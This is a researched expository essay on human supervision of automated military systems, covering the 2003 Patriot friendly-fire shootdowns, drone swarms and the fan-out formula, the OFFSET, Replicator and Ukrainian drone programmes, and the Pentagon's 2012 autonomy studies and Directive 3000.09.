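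On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a bombing run near Karbala in his F/A-18, CBS News reported. The Patriot system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare them and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on White's aircraft.

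Central Command gave a somewhat different account, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In both accounts, the officers believed there was a missile when there was none. Hawley's account also explains why the extra safeguard failed. Keeping the launchers on standby had moved the system from level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, where it acts unless someone vetoes it, to something close to level 5, where it waits for approval. The order to make the launchers ready had therefore become the approval to fire, but the officer who gave it did not realise this.

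An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

In a short published summary of its classified study of Patriot in the war, the Defense Science Board (2005) called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths.

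The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft did not share a picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war the enemy fired nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

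This is the base-rate problem again. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they misclassified one in a million, two million observations would still produce two false targets. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but it fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its targets were friendly. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to believe the screen, although eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate.

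The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews reported this as a finding that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy. That fairly describes the third shortfall, but it does not explain a broken transponder or a missing data link.

### Crews who could not question the system

Hawley doubted that more operator control would achieve much if the operators lacked the skill to use it. He explained that engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in heavy air traffic, where misidentification was much more likely. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

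When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for people to control each step. The war left the Army confident in the automatic mode, and it then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training.

Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and says that Army developers ignored his argument. He returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). After the shootdowns, the commander of the Army's air-defence school asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published an updated version of the 1992 paper as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), then wrote *Training for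 Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006). Hawley reviewed two decades of human-factors work on Patriot in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

He mainly criticised the training. Crews practised rote drills until they could join the duty rotation, so they knew the procedure for a missile symbol but had little practice in judging whether the symbol was wrong. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if somebody at the console has the authority to stop it. The law required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he thought officials were often satisfied with "a warm body" at the controls.

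Hawley was defending his own earlier warnings, and *Patriot Wars* is partly a memoir. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the rote drills, and the RAF board independently found that crews had learned to trust the system and had not trained on false alarms.

He went further than either board and doubted that even good training would be enough. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and their skills fade while the machine does the work. He still wanted to keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on controlling every shot. He argued that crews should use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely, but he was no longer sure what adequate training would look like.

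### Whether the operators trusted too much

Aboard the Vincennes, Rogers and his adviser acted on colleagues' reports that contradicted the computer, with fatal results. They would have done better to rely on the computer. The identification sailor did accept a misleading reading from his indicator, but the crew's other errors don't fit automation bias. Poor display design better explains some of them. Officials said Aegis had worked excellently, which was true of the radar and the data, but a crew also needs to find the right number in seconds. Crowe concluded that the system had performed as designed, but he still recommended separating crucial information from the rest.

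The Tornado shootdown comes closest to the usual lesson that operators trust automation too much. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, and Hawley's study named misuse of automation as a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. But these soldiers had followed their training and their rules. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for careless automation by managers and designers, and that term describes the Army's part better than "misuse" describes the crew's.

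Telling the crew to be more suspicious might not have saved the Tornado either. They had one minute to decide, with no IFF reply and no wider picture, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they hesitated. It would have been useful to know, for instance, that the computer's criteria were very broad and that friendly jets would be descending towards a nearby base. They could then have doubted this symbol without becoming suspicious of all of them.

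In the F/A-18 case, the launchers were on standby because commanders no longer trusted the system to fire on its own. This precaution failed because an officer misunderstood what his order would do in automatic mode, and trusting the system less would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

### Remedies and omissions

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large Aegis display and an IFF indicator that would automatically follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with airline codes, close to simulated enemies. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. Nobody was disciplined. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Carlucci had it withdrawn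 on Crowe's advice.

The quickest response to the Patriot shootdowns came after the second one, when the US Air Force barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to request permission. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more of them at the areas Patriot was defending. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

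The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews test their IFF transponders with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. By May 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence was putting these measures into effect.

The US Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to its engagement decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training or adopted the new methods researchers had recommended, and that it still moved soldiers out of the job before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when the test departed from its script.

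## Swarms, and how many robots one person can direct, 2000 to 2026

Patriot and Aegis crews had trouble supervising one automated system, even with several people at the consoles. Advocates of robot swarms hope that one person can direct dozens or hundreds of machines. The number one person can direct depends on how long each robot can work alone and whether the operator trusts it to do so.

### From soldiers to robots

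The first military studies of swarming were about people. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, written for RAND, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) proposed a doctrine in which armies would fight in small, scattered units called pods and clusters. They defined swarming as the "systematic pulsing of force and/or fire by dispersed, internetted units" (quoted in Spinuzzi, 2005, *Reading :: Swarming and the Future of Conflict*). The units strike from all directions at once, though they need not surround the enemy. For the same project, Sean Edwards wrote a RAND monograph that analysed ten historical cases and applied the lessons to future light forces.

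Arquilla and Ronfeldt considered secure flows of information necessary for swarming. In the Second World War, for example, a German submarine that found a convoy reported it by radio, and headquarters called in others so they could attack together. The same radio traffic helped the Allies find the submarines.

Paul Scharre applied the idea to robots in *The Coming Swarm* (2014), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He saw cheap uncrewed vehicles as a way to restore numbers to forces that had come to depend on a few expensive ships and aircraft. He described four ways to coordinate them: a central planner, a hierarchy of squad leaders, voting or bidding among the robots, and simple rules by which each robot reacts to its neighbours.

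In the swarm chapter of his 2017 study for CNA, Ilachinski then asked whether a swarm could be designed to do a particular job, and how to control it once it was moving. These questions hardly arise with soldiers, because a platoon leader ordered to harass a column of trucks knows the purpose and can improvise if the column turns round. A robot has only its rules and sensor readings, so someone has to work out beforehand which rules will produce harassment.

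### Three rules for a flock

The standard example of a rule-based swarm is a simulation that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. His artificial birds, called Boids, follow three rules:

1. Move towards the centre of the nearby Boids.
2. Keep a minimum distance from other Boids and from obstacles.
3. Match the speed and direction of the nearby Boids.

Scattered Boids draw together, turn together and flow around obstacles, sometimes splitting up and rejoining on the far side. They do this even though no Boid has information about the whole flock and no central program steers it.

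CNA used versions of these rules for simulated soldiers in the late 1990s, but getting real aircraft to follow them took longer. In 2011, a group in Lausanne flew fixed-wing drones that had to stay at different heights to avoid collisions. Ilachinski credits a team at Eötvös University in Hungary with the first real drone flock, which flew in 2014 without a central computer. The team had to deal with GPS errors, slow reactions and the limits of radio, which Reynolds could leave out of his simulation.

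Anyone can run a simulation to see how a flock behaves under a given set of rules. A swarm designer has to work backwards, from the desired group behaviour to the rules for each robot, and Ilachinski reported in late 2016 that no general method existed for this. Suppose a designer wants 20 drones to search a village without missing a street. A larger minimum distance in the second rule spreads them out, but if they spread too far, some lose contact with their neighbours and drift away. Strengthening the first rule to prevent this pulls the rest back into a clump. Settings that work for 20 drones over open fields may also fail for 15 among tall buildings. The designer can't settle the rules one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the other rules, the number of robots and the surroundings.

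Most designers therefore adjust the rules by trial and error until the group does roughly what they want. Some have a computer search for the rules. In reinforcement learning, the robots try actions and receive rewards, but if 20 drones together find a rocket launcher, it is unclear how much of the reward each should get. Evolutionary methods breed new rules from the most successful old ones, but may never find a solution. Both approaches need a lot of computing, and neither can cover every situation the robots might meet.

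Ilachinski also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. He infers that no single strategy for adapting will suit every situation. The theorem is less limiting in practice, because an army faces only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and a designer can use the regularities in real terrain and real enemies.

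Robots following simple rules can still do useful work. In an experiment from the 1990s, robots wandered at random around a pen littered with objects, without communicating. The chance that a robot would pick up or put down an object depended on how many similar objects it had come across. Over time, the robots sorted the objects into clusters. Ilachinski concedes that a central planner would have been more efficient, but argues that it would also have been more complex and less tolerant of errors. A commander short of time might reasonably prefer the planner.

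### Ways of commanding a swarm

Ilachinski classifies the task of directing many robots by how the operator's effort grows as robots are added, following a scheme that Lewis introduced in 2013. If the robots work independently, the operator attends to each in turn, so 20 robots take twice the effort of ten. If a single order covers the whole group, the effort hardly depends on the number of robots. If what one robot should do depends on what the others are doing, the effort can grow faster than the number of robots. In one study in which robots worked together to push boxes, the operators soon had little time for anything else.

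| Way of commanding | What the operator does | Effort as robots are added | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robots | Gives each robot its own route or task | Grows at least in step with the number | The operator runs out of time |
| Leaders | Steers one or a few robots that influence the rest | Roughly constant | The swarm may split |
| Chosen behaviours | Picks from a list, such as "loiter" or "rally here" | Roughly constant for simple missions | The combined effect is hard to predict |
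| Areas and goals | Names an area to search, a goal or a limit | Roughly constant | The order must be precise enough for a machine |

The operator can steer one robot as a leader, and the other robots' rules attract them to it. A designer can also reverse the attraction so that the others avoid the steered robot, as birds avoid a hawk, which makes it easier to split the swarm into groups. With a playbook, the operator calls a named plan, as a football team does. Each robot already has its part stored, which should reduce radio traffic.

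Timing makes all of these methods harder. The same order can have different effects depending on what the swarm is doing when it arrives, and Ilachinski cites research in which badly timed orders broke a swarm into fragments. An operator may therefore do better to let the robots settle before giving the next order. Waiting requires some confidence that they will settle, and a nervous operator who keeps correcting the swarm could disrupt it.

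The "roughly constant" entries also cover only the effort of giving orders. Suppose one order sends 100 drones to search a district, and each drone reports a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then receives ten reports a minute and has six seconds for each, or three seconds with 200 drones. If a person has to check every target, the work grows with the number of drones, however simple the original order was.

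### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offered a way to estimate how many robots one person can direct, a number they called fan-out. They started from the fact that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. A simple robot that drives in a given direction, for example, works well until it reaches a tree, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred to speak of interaction effort, because much of the work is thinking, which nobody can time directly.)

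Each robot goes through a cycle of interaction and neglect, so it takes up this share of the operator's time:

share per robot = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

The operator has only one whole share to give. Dividing one by the share per robot gives the fan-out:

robots per operator = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

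If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can direct 60/10 + 1 = 7 robots. While six work alone, the operator deals with the seventh. If each interaction also involves 10 seconds of waiting, while the video loads and the operator works out where the robot is, each robot takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time, and the number falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

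Seven is also a best case, because it leaves the operator no spare time. If one interaction takes 30 seconds instead of 10, each of the other six robots stands idle for 20 seconds. Real robots will also sometimes need help at the same moment, and some will stand idle while they wait.

Trust affects the formula's result only through the neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich observed that users who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner, and thought the effect needed more study. In the example, an operator who checked each robot after 20 seconds could direct only three. Too much trust can be as wasteful and harder to notice. If the operator leaves each robot alone for 120 seconds, although it works properly for only the first 60, the formula gives 13 robots. On average, only six of them are working properly at any moment, the same number as with seven robots and correct timing. Another six are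 performing below the acceptable minimum with nobody attending to them, which is the main concern if the robots are armed.

Olsen and Goodrich listed other limits. The operator has to remember what each robot is doing, so interaction takes longer as robots are added. A task may also be too small to use more robots, as when five are sent after two targets and the extra ones achieve nothing. Slowing the robots lengthens neglect time and improves fan-out, though the job then takes longer. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumed in their work on such teams that the robots performed independent tasks, which rules out much of what makes a group a swarm.

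For military use, a more serious omission from the fan-out formula is the quality of the operator's decisions. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to five seconds raises the fan-out from seven to 13. But if the operator spends the interaction deciding whether a truck is a launcher or a lorry full of pipes, halving the interaction time also halves the time for that decision.

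Researchers can measure fan-out as well as calculate it, either by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving or by giving a user too many robots and counting how many stay active. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* used the measured number to calculate interaction effort. If an operator keeps seven robots going and each stays active for 70 seconds per cycle, each must take about 10 seconds of attention. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), used neglect tolerance to work out how far an operator's free time could support other tasks or more robots. These methods suit robots that need attention one at a time, but in the large American trials operators gave orders to whole groups.

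### Perdix and the OFFSET trials

In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. When the Pentagon announced the test in January 2017, it said the drones had made collective decisions, flown in formation and adjusted to changes in their number. They had no leader and shared information with each other. The test showed that a hundred small aircraft could fly as a group after a rough launch. The announcement included no failure rate or measure of the operators' workload, so readers can learn little from it about how well a person could direct such a group in a fight.

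The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, went further with its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of upwards of 250 unmanned aircraft, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. The programme held six field exercises at Army sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported on the last one, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They belonged to a competing team led by the company Raytheon BBN.

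The team had about 200 real vehicles, a mix of small ground robots and quadcopters costing between $750 and $3,900 each, and could add simulated ones. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and could not see the real town or the robots directly. The team planned each mission beforehand in phases, such as gathering information, then locating an important target, then securing it. The commander started each phase and added orders as needed, for instance to survey the outside of a building.

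A central program called the dispatcher picked nearby robots with suitable equipment for each order. The robots then planned their own routes and avoided obstacles, and a fresh drone could replace one whose battery was running low. The commander could select particular robots but usually dealt with groups. In the table above, this counts as command by areas, goals and chosen behaviours. Because the dispatcher did much of the coordinating, the system only partly fits a definition of a swarm based on local rules.

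The exercises had many problems, some of them deliberate. The robots communicated over a mobile-phone network that needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so they periodically lost contact. Their GPS positions were only approximate. The interface announced failed orders aloud. Simulated enemies and bombs could also disable a robot, which then had to visit a "medic" or, if it was a drone, fly back to the launch area before rejoining the mission.

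At Fort Campbell, the team's two swarm commanders took turns while instruments recorded signs of mental effort, speech, hearing load and physical activity. An algorithm combined these measurements with a modelled value for visual load to estimate the commander's total workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent, or about 390, indicated overload. Adams and colleagues answered yes to the question in their title, but they also wrote that the estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold. This is somewhat at odds with the announcement from Oregon State University, Adams's employer, that the task did not impose "an undue workload".

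Both descriptions can be accurate if the periods of overload were short and numerous. An overload rate of 3.2 per cent is harmless if these periods occur at random, but dangerous if they occur whenever several robots fail at once or an enemy appears. The sample was also small and favourable, consisting of two trained commanders from the team that built the system.

The exercises also removed the hardest part of targeting. Printed markers, similar to barcodes, stood in for civilians, enemies, bombs and important targets, and the robots identified them by looking up each marker's number in a table. If the table listed an object as hostile, the commander had no reason to wonder whether it was a civilian. OFFSET is good evidence that one person can move 100 robots around a town and keep track of the mission, but not that the same person could also judge the robots' targets, because the commanders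 hardly had to.

### Replicator and what followed it

In 2023, the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline of August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines why the programme fell short. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials involved in the programme.

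Most of Replicator's drones were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget line, so it used money from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. American factories could not produce enough drones, and units received them without new doctrine for using them.

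Little of this had to do with whether soldiers trusted autonomy. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* had warned that many such projects would never be completed, and that units would rarely use some of the systems they did receive. It also warned that commanders might adopt systems too eagerly, without understanding how they could fail.

The Pentagon has since moved Replicator's work to a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Other programmes have focused on buying large numbers of drones. The Army's SkyFoundry partnership aims for millions within two to three years. SpektreWorks, a small firm, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

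The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, held a competition that the Ukrainian producer SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter won with a score of 99.3 out of 100. Their drone trails a fibre-optic cable back to its pilot, so it has a fan-out of one, meaning that each pilot flies one drone. This may well have been the right choice for a battlefield full of jamming, but it shows that buying more drones does not by itself reduce the number of people needed to fly them. Steckler expects the Army to end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

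Flying more cheap drones will require more pilots. The Army's new course for small lethal drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, but Ukrainian soldiers told journalists that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

### Drone groups in Ukraine

Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 drones a day, but most are controlled individually. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind each small attack drone, which puts the fan-out (the number of drones per person) well below one. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Ukraine would presumably need fewer pilots if autonomous coordination were replacing them on a large scale.

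Many of these drones do use AI. Some recognise targets, some navigate by comparing camera images with a map, and some have terminal guidance, which keeps a drone flying towards its pilot's chosen target if the radio link fails. Terminal guidance barely changes the fan-out. If a pilot flies a drone for 15 minutes and the software takes over for the last ten seconds, the formula gives 10/900 + 1, or about 1.01 drones per pilot.

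According to a CSIS estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 flights would produce 75 arrivals instead of 15. One pilot, still flying one drone at a time, could then get as many drones to their targets as five pilots could without it. Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that arrives may still miss.

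The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Its chief executive has an obvious interest in promoting autonomy, yet in January 2026 he called the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler also considers swarming immature. Groups of drones can share information and coordinate some of their movements, but at least one pilot remains in control, and the links between the drones can be jammed. Most of the interviews Steckler cites date from October 2025, and Ukrainian units change their equipment quickly, so his account may be somewhat out of date, though it agrees with the recruitment figures.

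Jamming is a strong reason to give a drone more autonomy, because a drone that can navigate and choose its actions alone does not need a radio link to a pilot. But jamming also makes it harder for robots to work together, because they must either observe one another or exchange information, usually by radio. Arquilla and Ronfeldt identified this dependence on communications in 2000. Friendly forces also interfere with one another on a crowded front, where hundreds of systems compete for the same frequencies and units sometimes jam their own drones.

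### Eight bottlenecks, and where trust comes in

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his example. Trust matters a great deal in some of them and hardly at all in others:

| Bottleneck | An example from the study | Role of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Limits how much trust a drone deserves |
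| Cultural inertia | Senior officers preferred crewed helicopters to drones | Some |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Almost none |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of an ageing surveillance drone | Public trust matters, operators' trust does not |
| Industrial challenges | US manufacturers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | None |
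| Testing and evaluation | The Pentagon ordered a cut of nearly 74 per cent in its testing office's staff in 2025 | Supplies the evidence for trust |
| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update during combat operations | Direct |
| Oversight | Permission to fire could take five minutes or an hour | Determines what people delegate |

Steckler's best case study suggests that a drone's limitations and its operators' workload matter more than trust, which he concludes will ultimately determine how widely the military uses these systems. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014, the Army tried a similar pairing with the older Shadow drone, as a stopgap for a scout helicopter it was giving up. The Shadow took a long time to launch and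 could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already overloaded and had no attention to spare for a second aircraft with a troublesome connection.

Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. The crews' low trust in the drone was well calibrated, but anyone measuring reliance would have found very little of it and might have recommended training the crews to trust the drone. The Army's problem was that it did not act on what the crews had learned. Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, and it continued the programme until 2025.

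In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a Navy officer, blames the lack of doctrine and training. This case is harder to judge because it is impossible to tell whether the delay was disuse or good sense without knowing how good the update was. A captain under missile attack has strong reasons to keep software whose faults the crew already knows.

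Human oversight can delay a swarm, so time matters as well as trust. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A small drone with half an hour of battery life would have to land before an hour-long wait ended. Commanders could avoid the delay by approving targets in advance or letting the machine decide, but both require more confidence in what the swarm will do. Steckler would keep people responsible for decisions such as how many civilians a strike might harm, but accepts full autonomy for tasks like intercepting a missile headed for a city.

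Testing could supply that confidence. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and its soldiers do much of the testing at the front. One told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works when a single cheap drone fails. But a swarm's faults may appear only when many robots act together, so a unit could fly each drone successfully for months and still not know what 100 of them would do at once.

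## The Pentagon's studies of autonomy, 2012 to 2016

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan received drones in a hurry and often learned to use them in combat. According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the Pentagon fielded it. The Pentagon had asked the Board how to use autonomy more aggressively. The Board replied that proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing were underused, and blamed poor design, badly coordinated research, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust.

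### The case against levels

The Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on levels of autonomy and advised the department to abandon the idea of levels. It had watched the armed services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money arguing over definitions. Much of this work relied on popular versions of Sheridan's scale, which planners had turned into a development schedule with each level as a milestone, though Sheridan had meant the levels to describe what the person and the computer were doing at a given moment.

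A drone does several tasks at once, and each can have a different level of autonomy. It may hold its altitude by itself while one person aims the camera and another decides whether to fire. The division of work also changes during a flight, so no single level describes the whole mission.

The Board's more practical complaint was that engineers aiming for a level of autonomy add functions to the machine and neglect the displays and tools that would let an operator confirm what it is doing. The resulting design is often brittle, meaning that it works in expected conditions but fails badly outside them. The services then have to assign more people to make up for its failings.

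The Board also thought that talk of levels frightened commanders by suggesting that machines would eventually escape human control. It insisted that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. But commanders still have reason to worry. Somebody decides to launch a Harpy, but once it is in the air it can attack a radar with nobody supervising it.

### One drone mission seen three ways

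The Board proposed that, instead of using levels of autonomy, designers examine who uses a system at each level of command, how the work shifts during a mission, and which trade-offs the design involves. For example, a Predator, a large drone that a crew flies remotely, might be sent to find a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

The Board distinguished three echelons. The crew fly the drone and operate its sensors. A team leader plans the route and coordinates the drone with other aircraft, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and decides how to use the available forces. Most autonomy at the time helped the crew, for example by flying the aircraft between points on a map. But software could also help the team leader find a replacement when the drone runs low on fuel, or help the commander decide whether to commit the only available drone to the launcher. A single autonomy level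 for the Predator would leave out both of these uses, because that software runs on the ground.

The division of work between people and software changes during the mission. Before take-off, software can plan the route and alternatives, and the commander can set limits on what the drone may do alone. The drone then follows its route to the search area while the crew watch. When the launcher drives off, the plan no longer fits. Software might detect the change and suggest a new route, but the team leader may want to take back the decision because the launcher is now heading for a town. Afterwards the drone can fly home, land and sort its video by itself. The Board found that most of the effort had gone into the part of the mission that goes to plan.

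The Board listed five trade-offs, which apply to the launcher search as follows:

| Trade-off | A choice in the launcher search | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness: best results in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | Use a search pattern designed for open farmland | The launcher enters a town, where the pattern is useless |
| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | Rarely check whether the plan still fits, to save computing power | The drone keeps searching a field the launcher has left |
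| Impact: central or distributed control | Let each drone choose its own search area | Staff need many more people to coordinate the drones |
| Perspectives: local or global view | Zoom in on one set of tyre tracks | The crew miss a bus coming down the road |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Have the crew handle every detail of the flying | They have less attention for the purpose of the mission |

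The Board illustrated these trade-offs with figures from real drone operations. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. It was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol, and 85 patrols of that size would have taken 14,450 people. The extra data from the Predator required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Board also thought that automatic take-off and landing could reduce 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs. It did not explain the basis for these figures, but they support its warning that adding technology to an uncrewed aircraft can increase the number of people it needs.

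The framework works best as a list of questions. It has no method for weighing the answers, so two engineers could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. The trade-offs are also hard to distinguish, and in one list the Board itself swapped the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives".

### What Directive 3000.09 required

On 21 November 2012, four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive required designers to ensure that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

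The policy does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS says he was "simply wrong". Because the policy asks only for "appropriate" human judgement, the same rule can cover both a planned bombing raid and a missile defence system with seconds to react. It also allows a commander to claim that switching on a weapon hours before it fired was sufficient judgement.

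Under the directive's testing rules, weapons had to work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon, perhaps by hiding a launcher under a heated tent. A weapon that could not complete an attack within the time its operator intended had to stop or request further instructions. After any change to the system, testers had to check that its safety features still worked and examine each new operating state. According to the 2012 text, these measures "will ensure" that weapons behave as anticipated, which is more than any test can do. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) uses the more realistic phrase "provide sufficient confidence".

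Three kinds of weapon could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

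Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other system, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive the review's requirements, except the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. A new air-defence system like Patriot or Aegis would presumably have avoided the senior review, even though the best-documented accidents involved those two systems. The exception is understandable, because a missile attack leaves little time to respond.

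The directive did not apply to most decision aids. It excluded unarmed drones, cyberspace systems and mines, among other things. It did not mention advisory software, but because it covered only weapon systems, including software built into them, it would not have applied to a stand-alone program that ranked targets or proposed plans. For example, an unarmed drone might photograph a launcher, a classifier on the ground label it, a planning program pick an artillery battery, and the crew fire an unguided shell. The directive's tests and senior review would not apply to any of these steps, even though software found the target and chose how to attack it.

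Campaigners objected that the directive allowed autonomous weapons at all. Two days before it appeared, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a report supporting a ban on such weapons. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote that the policy looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. Gubrud was right about the presumption, since the directive regulated these weapons and did not forbid any of them outright. The policy lasted more than ten years without a major update, according to Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted it.

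### Shared awareness and the return of levels

Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist, took up the Board's idea of collaboration between person and machine but kept the levels of automation, for which she and Kaber had devised a ten-level scheme in 1999. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which set out her vision of the service's future, began with problems found in four decades of research. For instance, people who supervise automation lose track of what is happening, and decision aids often make people slower without making them more accurate.

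Endsley's main remedy was shared situation awareness. Situation awareness means having the relevant data, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. She wanted pilot and machine to exchange all three so each could adjust to the other.

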